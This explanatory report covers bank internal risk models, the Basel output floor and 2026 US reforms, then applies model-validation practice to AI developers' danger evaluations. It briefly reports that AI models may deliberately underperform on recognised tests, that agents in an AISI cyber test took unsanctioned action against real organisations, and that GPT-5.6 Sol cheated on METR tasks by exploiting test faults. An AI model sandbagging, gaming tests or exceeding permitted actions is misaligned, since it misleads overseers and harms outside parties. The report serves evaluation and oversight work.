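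*Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* compared 32 banking groups' risk estimates for the same governments, banks and companies. The committee calculated how each group's capital ratio would change if it replaced its own estimates with typical ones. Starting from a ratio of 10%, the change could be as much as two percentage points in either direction, though it was less than one point for 22 of the 32 groups. The groups largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were in absolute terms.

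The committee also examined the average risk weights of about 100 banks. It attributed up to three quarters of the variation to differences in what the banks owned, and the rest to the practices of banks and supervisors. A low average weight is therefore weak evidence that a bank's model understates risk, since the bank may hold safer loans. The exercises could not show whether the low estimates were wrong or whether banks had chosen them to save capital.

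### Whether the errors favoured the banks

Three later studies looked for a link between banks' estimates and their incentives, each with a different method.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses loan records from Germany, where banks moved to their own models in stages after 2007. During the transition, a bank had some loans under its model and others under the fixed risk weights, so the researchers could compare loans made by the same bank in the same economy. The default rate for loans under the models was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. These loans had lower risk weights than the others, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

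The banks seem to have recognised the extra risk when they set prices, since they charged higher interest on the loans under the models, but left it out of the estimates they gave the supervisor. A bank might underestimate risk by honest mistake, especially during the financial crisis, but the loans under fixed weights went through the same crisis. The use test exists to prevent banks from using one estimate of risk for their own decisions and giving the supervisor another.

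By the figures in the previous section, a bank that made an error of that size, reporting a default probability of 0.5% when the true probability was 1%, would hold 29% too little capital before the adjustment for maturity.

Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), studied large US loans that several banks made jointly. Each bank reported its own default probability for the borrower, so differences between the estimates could not come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more or is harder to challenge. In a 2014 version of the study, the gap between banks' average estimates reached one percentage point.

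Because this comparison shows which banks were more optimistic but not which were right, Plosser and Santos also checked the estimates against the interest rates on the loans. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates explained the rates less well, which suggests that they were less informative as well as lower.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted backtesting exceptions at 18 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe and found that the count rose in the quarter after a bank's capital fell. A fall of one standard deviation in capital preceded about 1.3 extra exceptions, twice the total an accurate model should produce in a quarter. Turbulent markets could also explain this pattern, because they reduce capital and cause exceptions at the same time. The researchers therefore also used the jump in the multiplier at five exceptions, which changes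 how much a bank gains from understating its risk, and found that banks' behaviour changed with that incentive.

Banks sometimes overstate their trading risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang, in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. They expected 74 exceptions and found two. A bank with plenty of capital may prefer a high estimate that keeps it safely in the green zone. Together, the trading studies suggest that a bank's estimates can be cautious for years and become unreliable when capital is short, which is when the supervisor most needs them.

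### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

The best-known failure of a single model happened at JPMorgan Chase. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. In January 2012, the position pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk. The bank temporarily raised the limit while the office finished a new model.

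The new model took effect at the end of January. It cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This ended the breach without making the position any safer, and the traders then enlarged the position. The bank had told its supervisor that a new model would sharply reduce value at risk, and the supervisor did not question this at the time.

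The bank's own *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) found that staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. To measure how far a rate had moved, one formula mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility.

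In May, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank lost about $6 billion on the position during 2012.

Backtesting was poorly suited to catching this. The new model was used for just over three months, and even an accurate model would have averaged less than one exception in that time. Backtesting also depends on honest daily results, and the traders had understated their losses. The bank later had to cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million as a result. A supervisor could have learned more by asking on the first day why the new model had halved the estimated risk of an unchanged portfolio.

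### The banks' case for their own models

Banks reply that uniform rules also mismeasure risk, and that the errors change which loans banks make. The current US standard calculation, for example, gives every corporate loan a risk weight of 100%. At the 8% minimum, a bank must hold $8 of capital against a $100 loan whether the borrower is financially strong or weak.

Suppose a bank lends to a strong company with a 0.1% chance of default and a weak one with a 3% chance. After expected losses and other costs, it earns $0.40 a year on the loan to the strong company and $1.20 on the loan to the weak one (both figures are invented). The Basel formula for banks' own estimates would require $2.37 of capital for the first loan and $10.28 for the second.

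| Borrower | Return on capital, flat weight | Return on capital, Basel formula |
|---|---|---|
| Strong company | 5.0% | 16.9% |
| Weak company | 15.0% | 11.7% |

Under the flat weight, the riskier loan is three times as profitable per dollar of capital, so a bank has a reason to lend to the weak company and leave the strong one to investors who face no such rule. The formula requires a similar amount of total capital, $12.65 instead of $16.00, but it makes the safer loan more profitable by that measure.

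This argument is why regulators allowed the models, but it holds only if the bank reports 3% for the weak company. If the bank reports 1%, the requirement falls to $7.38 and the return rises to 16.3%, close to the return on the strong borrower. When a bank can manipulate its model, part of the distortion the model was meant to remove comes back, and the supervisor cannot easily see it, whereas everyone knows how crude the fixed weight is.

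The argument supports finer standard weights as much as it supports internal models. A rule with separate weights for strong and weak companies would remove some of the distortion without letting each bank estimate its own probabilities.

### The output floor

As a compromise, the Basel Committee decided in December 2017 to end the use of internal models for operational risk, restrict them for loans to large companies and banks, and set a floor that limits how far the remaining models can lower a bank's total risk-weighted assets. When the floor is fully in force, that total may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculations would give.

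The following bank is invented, with amounts in billions of euros.

| Loans | Amount | Bank's own weight | Risk-weighted assets | Standard weight | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 50 | 15% | 7.5 | 30% | 15.0 |
| Large companies | 30 | 50% | 15.0 | 80% | 24.0 |
| Consumers | 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 75% | 7.5 |
| Total | 90 | | 28.5 | | 46.5 |

The floor is 72.5% of €46.5 billion, or €33.7 billion. The bank's own total is lower, so the bank must use the floor. At 8%, its minimum capital rises from €2.28 billion to about €2.70 billion.

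The floor applies to the total, so it does not correct any one estimate. The bank's mortgage figure is half the standard one and would be below the floor on its own, but a more cautious estimate elsewhere could offset it.

Once the floor applies, small changes in the bank's estimates no longer affect its requirement. If the bank lowered its mortgage weight from 15% to 10%, its own total would fall to €26.0 billion, but it would still need capital against €33.7 billion. If it found that its loans to companies were riskier than it had thought and raised their weight from 50% to 60%, its total would rise to €31.5 billion and the requirement would still not change. The bank therefore has no capital incentive to understate its risks or hide a mistake, which gives the supervisor more reason to believe its estimates.

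However, the floor brings back some of the mispricing. If the bank lends another €100 million to a very safe company that its own model weights at 20%, the loan adds €20 million of risk-weighted assets under that model. Under the floor, it adds 72.5% of the standard €80 million, or €58 million, nearly three times as much.

Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. The last column applies each rate to the invented bank.

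| Place | Rate | Date for 72.5% | Risk-weighted assets of the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 55% in 2026 | 2030 | €28.5 billion (floor has no effect) |
| UK | 60% from 1 January 2027 | 2030 | €28.5 billion (floor has no effect) |
| Canada | 67.5% | None | €31.4 billion |

The EU's rate rises by five percentage points a year until 2029, so the floor would first affect this bank in 2028, when the rate reaches 65%. Companies without a rating from an outside agency normally have a standard risk weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, however, EU law lets a bank use a weight of 65% when calculating the floor if it estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less, so the floor still depends partly on the bank's own estimates.

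Canada began raising its capital floor for banks before other countries did, but in February 2025 its banking regulator, OSFI, postponed the remaining increases until further notice. OSFI did this because it was unclear when other countries would apply the same rules, and it did not want to put Canadian banks at a disadvantage. It promised to give banks at least two years' notice before resuming the increases.

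### The US proposal of March 2026

The United States already had a stricter limit than any of these. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) explains that the largest banks calculate their capital ratios twice, once with the standard approach and once with their own models, and must meet the more demanding result. The Collins Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, makes the generally applicable requirements a minimum for everyone, so the US floor is in effect 100% of the standard requirement.

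On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to drop banks' own models for credit and operational risk. The proposal would be compulsory for nine banking groups: the eight that regulators consider most important to the global financial system and one other very large international bank. These groups would make a single calculation, using standard weights for loans and a formula based on income and expenses for operational risk. Banks could still use their own models for market risk.

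In the memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026) argue that the model-based approach has added complexity and burden without enough benefit. They argue that standard weights are simpler and treat large banks more consistently. They expect little loss of sensitivity to risk, because the yearly stress test already adds a forward-looking requirement for each large bank. They do not accuse banks of manipulating their models.

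The agencies' estimates, which Debevoise reproduces, show the models' effect. The figures are risk-weighted assets in billions of dollars for the nine groups in June 2025, and the totals include small deductions.

| Risk | Current standard approach | Current model-based approach | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7,235 | 4,890 | 6,165 |
| Operational | None | 1,745 | 927 |
| Decline in the credit of derivatives counterparties | None | 280 | 207 |
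| Market | 453 | 453 | 546 |
| Total | 7,673 | 7,362 | 7,820 |

For credit risk, the banks' models gave a figure 32% below the standard one. The model-based approach also covered operational risk, which the standard approach leaves out, so the two totals differed by only 4%. Once the agencies added the capital buffers, the model-based approach required $764 billion of the highest-quality capital and the standard approach $858 billion. The groups had to meet a requirement of $860 billion, almost exactly the standard figure. The models had nearly stopped affecting the requirement, although the banks still had to maintain them. The staff's complaint about burden is therefore easy to accept, but removing the models in the US offers little evidence about the effect of removing them where they still lower requirements.

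Banks' own judgement would keep a smaller role. Corporate borrowers that a bank rates as investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default, would get a weight of 65%. To qualify, according to Debevoise, the bank must use the same rating system for important business decisions, review its grades at least once a year and have the system independently validated every year. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the agencies expect about 53% of corporate loans on the balance sheets of the eight most important groups to qualify.

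Under the proposal, the bank ranks borrowers by risk and the regulator sets the level of risk. This fits the 2013 evidence quite well, because banks agreed on which borrowers were safer but disagreed on how risky they were. A bank can still benefit from judging a borrower too favourably at one point, the boundary of investment grade, so supervisors will need to watch how many borrowers are rated just above it.

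### Trading models without a floor

Banks would still be able to use models for market risk. Jones Day attributes this different treatment to the high-frequency data available for trading, which let a bank calibrate a model and a supervisor test it. Banks would use a standard calculation by default and would need approval for each trading desk where they wanted to use a model. Aiken and colleagues add that models can measure risk more accurately where the data and the models are robust.

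The agencies rejected the Basel floor for these models. According to Jones Day, the standard figure would instead cap a firm's market-risk requirement. Suppose the standard calculation gives $100 million. If the bank's own model gives $60 million, its requirement would be $60 million, whereas a 72.5% floor applied to market risk alone would make it $72.5 million. If the model gives $130 million, the requirement would be $100 million.

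Approval by desk could also let a bank lower its total requirement by choosing which desks to submit, even if none of its models were designed to understate risk. Suppose two desks each have a standard requirement of $100 million, and the bank's models give $70 million for one and $130 million for the other. Both methods give a total of $200 million, but if the bank seeks approval only for the first desk, its requirement falls to $170 million. Jones Day advises banks to assess the effects desk by desk and weigh whether approval is worth seeking. A supervisor could limit the problem by asking for model results for every desk, including those where the bank prefers the standard calculation.

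Daily data make a bad trading model easier to detect, but Begley and colleagues found that banks understated trading risk even though supervisors were counting their exceptions. The agencies' argument is therefore a better reason to prefer trading models to credit models than to go without a floor. The amounts at stake are fairly small, since market risk makes up about 7% of risk-weighted assets under the proposal and the new rules would raise it by about a fifth.

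Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, cast the only vote against the proposals, which passed 6 to 1. Jones Day reports that he counted more than 20 material departures from the Basel standard that would lower requirements, including the missing floor, and warned of an international race to the bottom. He did not object to replacing banks' credit models, which an earlier plan he backed as head of supervision in 2023 would also have done. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, reports that the earlier plan would have raised capital by as much as 20% for some banks and stalled after an intense industry campaign. The 2026 proposals, together with planned changes to the stress test, would lower capital by 4.8%. Regulators in both administrations wanted to stop using banks' credit models but disagreed about how much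 capital to require.

The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. In November, the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the rules as premature because they were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The suit accuses Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, of meeting secretly with the chiefs of large banks to shape the proposal. On 1 December, Bowman told a House committee that she expected to finalise the rules shortly. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve gave no specific date, while *Lazít a Fed* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, reports that she expected to finish before the end of the year.

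Portfolio adds that bankers and lawyers expect no major changes to the final text, though banks are still contesting some of the standard weights. One dispute concerns credit lines that a bank may cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. Banks hold no capital against these lines now, and the proposal would require capital against 10% of the unused amount. Banks warn that this could make them offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

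## Independent checking of internal risk models

A bank cannot always wait for results to show that a model is wrong, so it has people who did not build the model check its design, its data and how staff use it. AI developers need such checks more because they have even fewer results to learn from.

### Model risk

In banking, a model is a method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as a borrower's probability of default. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or used incorrectly. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a bank's model is the method it uses to estimate danger, not the AI model itself.

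The standard account of model risk is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A model can contain an error in its theory, data or code, as JPMorgan's spreadsheet did in 2012. An accurate model can also mislead people who use it for a purpose its builders did not intend. For example, even an accurate measurement of how much a developer's AI helps novices does not support reassurance about organised groups.

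### What banks do

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses, is preparing to use or has recently retired. Each entry should list the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks. The entry should also list any other models that feed into that model, since an error in one can spread to the rest. AI developers have the same problem when they rate each new model by comparing it with the last one. An inventory would show how many current ratings depend on a single old assessment.

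The model's builders document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. Validators use this documentation but also examine the model themselves. They assess whether the design makes sense and the data suit the purpose, and they vary the inputs to see whether the output changes sensibly. They also backtest the model where they have enough data.

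Monitoring continues while the bank uses the model. When staff overrule the model's output, the bank should track whether they were right. If overrides are frequent, or usually improve the result, the model probably needs rebuilding. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence resembles an override. If later evidence often showed that such precautions were justified, that would suggest the tests were too weak.

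The 2011 guidance calls good criticism of a model "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has poor incentives if their bonus depends on a product launch, and no influence if the head of product can ignore them. The best evidence of influence is a record of models the bank changed because of validation. Managers who use a model are less reliable critics because they seldom question results that benefit them.

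Banks also adjust model results to allow for known weaknesses, but an adjustment can look more cautious than it is. If a bank's model estimates volatility at half its true level and losses follow a normal distribution, losses will stay within the model's 99% value at risk on only about 88% of days. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks to demonstrate that an adjustment is cautious, and not to use it as an excuse for failing to improve a poor model. An AI developer that adds a safety margin to its risk estimates should likewise have to show that the margin is cautious.

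### The US change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, to replace SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, the main elements of validation, inventories, documentation and internal audit, but gives much less detail about each. The table compares both versions with the UK equivalent, SS1/23, the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023).

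| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | SS1/23 (in force since May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion of assets | Firms with permission to use their own models for capital requirements |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods with numerical output | Complex quantitative methods with numerical output | Quantitative methods with output in numbers or words |
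| Regular checks | Review of each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model | Self-assessment of the firm's whole approach at least once a year |
| Validators | Generally no role in building or using the model, and no stake in the result | Independent enough to be objective | No role in development, and no stake in approval |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |

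Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone", and regulators can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. A supervisor that finds a bank has skipped validation must therefore show one of these problems, not just cite the guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and the OCC's comments indicate that the old guidance had been applied more rigidly than regulators intended, especially at small banks.

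Orrick, a law firm, also finds that the new text gives less weight to independence. The text drops the detailed passages on validators' pay, reporting lines and authority to challenge developers, and makes the quality of validation depend on rigour instead of organisational structure. This is only partly a change, because the 2011 version already judged independence by actions and outcomes. But outsiders can't check rigour as easily as they can check reporting lines.

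Both versions let a bank use a model before validation is complete. The 2011 version allowed this for practical reasons, such as a lack of data, and required the bank to add other controls. SR 26-2 also gives "an urgent business need" as an example, although it still advises limits on use or closer monitoring. An AI developer could call almost any release urgent when a competitor has just launched a model, so copying this exception would be unwise.

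The regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. The exclusion applies to the tools banks use and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. As a result, the guidance would cover only part of some risk estimates. Murray and colleagues, for instance, estimated cyber risk using human experts and a language model playing experts. If a bank did the same, the guidance would cover its statistical model but not the language model supplying the inputs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

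The UK approach, set out in the Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), suits AI developers better in some respects. It covers quantitative methods that produce a verbal rating, which is relevant because developers mostly state their conclusions in words. It also makes a named senior manager responsible for the firm's approach to model risk. Its principles apply regardless of technology and cover the risks of using AI in models. However, amendments by the Bank of England (2026) state that these expectations are not conditions for approval to use an internal model.

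### Validating an AI developer's evidence

The EU Code already requires some of what a bank's validator would look for. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a rigorous evaluation must have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting) and external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere), and other people must be able to reproduce it. The next table applies banking's main checks to three kinds of evidence.

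| Evidence | Is the design sound? | Is it still valid? | Does it match what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Do the tasks match the steps of the harm scenario? Did the model see the answers in training? | Do new tools or larger computing budgets raise the score? | Do models with higher scores help people more in uplift studies? |
| Safeguard test | Do the testers have the skill and time of the attackers in the scenario? | Do the safeguards stop newly discovered jailbreaks? | Did monitoring after release find more misuse than the test implied? |
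| Expert forecast | Who chose the experts, and does one of them determine the result? | Have the experts seen the latest evidence? | How accurate were their earlier forecasts? |

When checking benchmark results, the validator should read a sample of the model's attempts as well as the scores. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the test software failed, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. These explanations imply very different risks.

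A safeguard test needs especially frequent checks, because attackers look for whatever the last test missed. The validator should also find out whether the test used requests like those the developer used to train its filter, since a filter that blocks 99% of familiar requests may do much worse on new ones. Monitoring data help, but they include only the misuse that the developer detects, so a low count may reflect weak detection.

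A forecast based on several experts' estimates can depend heavily on how the developer combines them. Suppose five experts estimate that 10, 15, 20, 25 and 200 people a year will attempt an attack. The median is 20 and the mean is 54. In the earlier invented example, where safeguards fail against 10% of attackers and the model raises their chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, the median gives 0.008 extra attacks a year and the mean gives about 0.022. The validator should not discard the estimate of 200 just because it is unusual, since that expert may know of a group that the others have missed. The validator should ask for the expert's reasons before the developer chooses how to combine the estimates.

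Banking practice helps least with the right-hand column of the table, because developers can check intermediate predictions but not the frequency of catastrophes. For models that a bank cannot test fully, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that senior managers should know about the limitation and that the bank should add other controls, such as restrictions on use. When a prediction takes a long time to check, banks should also track early signs of error. A developer could, for example, check each month whether attempts to misuse its model exceed the number it assumed.

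### A worked finding

Suppose a developer gives its AI model a cyber test of 200 tasks. The model solves 76 of them, or 38%. The developer's next tier begins at 50%. The developer adds a safety margin of ten points to the score, gets 48%, and concludes that the model is below the tier.

A validator reads the attempts and finds that a software tool crashed on 30 of the failed tasks before the model could finish. After staff repair the tool and rerun those tasks, the model solves 18. The validator also finds that the training data contained published solutions to ten of the tasks the model had solved, so those successes are weak evidence of its ability.

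| Version of the result | Solved | Tasks | Score | Score plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 200 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Remove the ten leaked tasks only | 66 | 190 | 34.7% | 44.7% |
| Repair the tool only | 94 | 200 | 47.0% | 57.0% |
| Make both corrections | 84 | 190 | 44.2% | 54.2% |

With both corrections, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. If the developer had corrected only for leaked answers, the correction would have been valid, but it would have made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model was below the tier.

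The margin may also be too small. If the 190 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the 95% interval around the corrected score extends about seven points either way. That leaves three points of the margin for weak elicitation, later updates and everything else.

The developer should then use its inventory to find every other assessment that relied on the faulty tool. If it tested the previous model with the same software, that model's score may also be too low, and comparing the two scores would hide the error. The validator should record the finding, the correction and the person responsible for it, and should have the authority to hold the release until the new result is ready.

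### Who is responsible under the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. Developers can choose how to allocate them, but are presumed to have met the requirement if they follow the arrangement below. Small companies have simpler options.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or other independent body |
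| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and monitor it, including by conducting assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

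The arrangement does not include a separate validator. If the chief risk officer's team conducts the risk assessment, it cannot also check it independently. Internal audit could check it, but under the 2011 US guidance, audit staff who validated a model could not assess the bank's whole system of model control. A developer could solve this by having research staff run the evaluations and the risk officer's team validate them, or by creating a separate validation team.

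Commitment 8 also requires developers to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more here than in most banks, because a validator may need to repeat a compute-intensive test with even more compute. The Code's signs of a healthy culture include open challenge of decisions and enough independence for staff to assess risk without bias. The Code does not explicitly give the risk officer or the auditor the power to stop a release, so a developer that wants its checkers to have influence in the banking sense must grant that power itself.

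The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. The report starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding law and the rule's purpose, and compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities. A checklist makes a missing role easier to notice, but it doesn't show whether the person in a role has any influence.

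### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) proposes a way to provide the assurance that Commitment 8 requires. Internal auditors report to a company's board on whether its controls work. They could examine the AI model, the systems around it or the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance stay current longer and cost less, but they can miss a badly designed test at a company with excellent committees.

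Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. The head can give each specialist only the information needed for the job, which limits the risk of leaks. An entirely external team would be more independent but would expose more secrets, while an internal team might lack scarce technical skills.

Developers disclose some outside checks, but these are mostly narrow. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues listed METR's assessments of dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's of scheming and deception, and Irregular's of cyber abilities. Developers also publish security certificates. The researchers found little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Readers can often learn from these disclosures who tested an AI model, but seldom whether anyone inside the company could have overturned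 the risk estimate.

### External audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should verify developers' claims using confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, auditors get more access and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations may gain influence or work if audits become common.

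Some states have begun to pass laws on external audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028, and California adopted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in 2026.

A yearly audit may be too infrequent for evidence about a particular AI model. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so roughly three could occur between audits. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, and add reviews after new releases and serious incidents. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change.

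### Whether a paid checker can be independent

Employees who check a developer's risk models depend on it for their salaries, and outside auditors may want their contracts renewed, so both have a reason to be lenient. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) objects that internal audits are not independent and that their enforcement depends on the company's goodwill. Hiring outsiders does not remove the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

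Internal checkers see things that outsiders do not, such as abandoned tests and disagreements among staff. That is a good reason to have them, but it does not make them independent. Direct access to the board does more for their independence, provided the board is willing to delay a profitable release.

Another reply is that companies in many industries pay their own auditors, and rules can limit the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They would also create a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The Code is stricter and requires an "independent external" party to have no financial dependence on the developer. A large firm that earns 2% of its income from the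 developer might meet that requirement, but a small specialist that earns half its income from the developer would not.

Under these rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. An auditor would then lose nothing by giving a developer bad news, but the public body would need enough expertise to choose well.

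A board can also test its validators directly by having a trusted expert plant errors in an evaluation without telling them, then counting how many they find and report. If the expert planted five similar errors and the validators reported all of them, the board could be 95% confident that they catch more than about 55% of errors of that kind. The exercise would measure competence and willingness to report, but a validator who reports a planted error may still keep quiet about a real one that would delay a launch. To assess that risk, the board needs the record of past findings and what the company changed because of them.

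## Explaining a difference between internal and external results

An outside evaluator and a developer can test the same AI model and report very different results. One of them may have made a mistake, or both may be right because they tested different versions, gave the model different tools or counted success differently. The developer needs to find the cause before it corrects or defends its estimate.

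### Eight causes of difference

Without a published formula like the one banks have, an AI developer has to compare the two set-ups and rerun the tests, changing one setting at a time.

| Cause | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exchange exact version identifiers and run the same test on both versions |
| Safeguards on or off | Run the same test both ways |
| Elicitation effort | Run the developer's model with the evaluator's prompts and agent software |
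| Tools and budget | Plot the score against computing time and see whether it is still rising at the limit |
| Scoring | Score the same saved attempts under both rules |
| Sample size | Compare confidence intervals and repeat the runs |
| Threat scenario | Compare the instructions, the starting access and the assumed attacker |
| Judgement | Give both teams the same evidence and ask what would change their minds |

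Reruns can measure most of these effects, but they cannot settle a disagreement of judgement.

### Version and safeguards

A model's name doesn't identify exactly which version somebody tested, because developers keep changing models up to release and often afterwards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra rather than the released one.

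Evaluators also differ in whether they leave the safeguards on. For its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. CyberScoop reports that after agents in one of AISI's tests took unsanctioned action against real organisations, the institute acknowledged that these test conditions do not reflect how the public gets the models.

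A test without safeguards still measures what the model can do, so a developer can't dismiss a high external score just because the safeguards were off. In the EU Code's glossary, which Zacherl reproduces, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

### Effort, tools and budget

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two models had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

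The measured success rate depended on how long AISI let each run continue. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's median time as 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. At least six of its 11 successful runs must have taken at least that long. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded a success rate of at most 45%, even though the model succeeded every time it was allowed to finish. In separate work, AISI found that compute limits also affect how fast models appear to progress.

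AISI describes its results as a minimum, since better agent software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. But some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching the network. A developer could fairly ask for a rerun from the intended starting position, and AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network. The error doesn't justify ignoring the result, because the newer models succeeded under the same conditions in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

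Developers make set-up errors too. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. A developer that checks only the evaluator's set-up will miss errors in its own that could explain a gap.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. If a developer got nine successes in 12 runs of the same test, the two results might differ only by chance. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where the uncertainty is large and stops where the estimate is precise enough. This uses a limited budget better than giving every task the same number of runs.

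### Scoring

In June, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR calculated the result in three ways.

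| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

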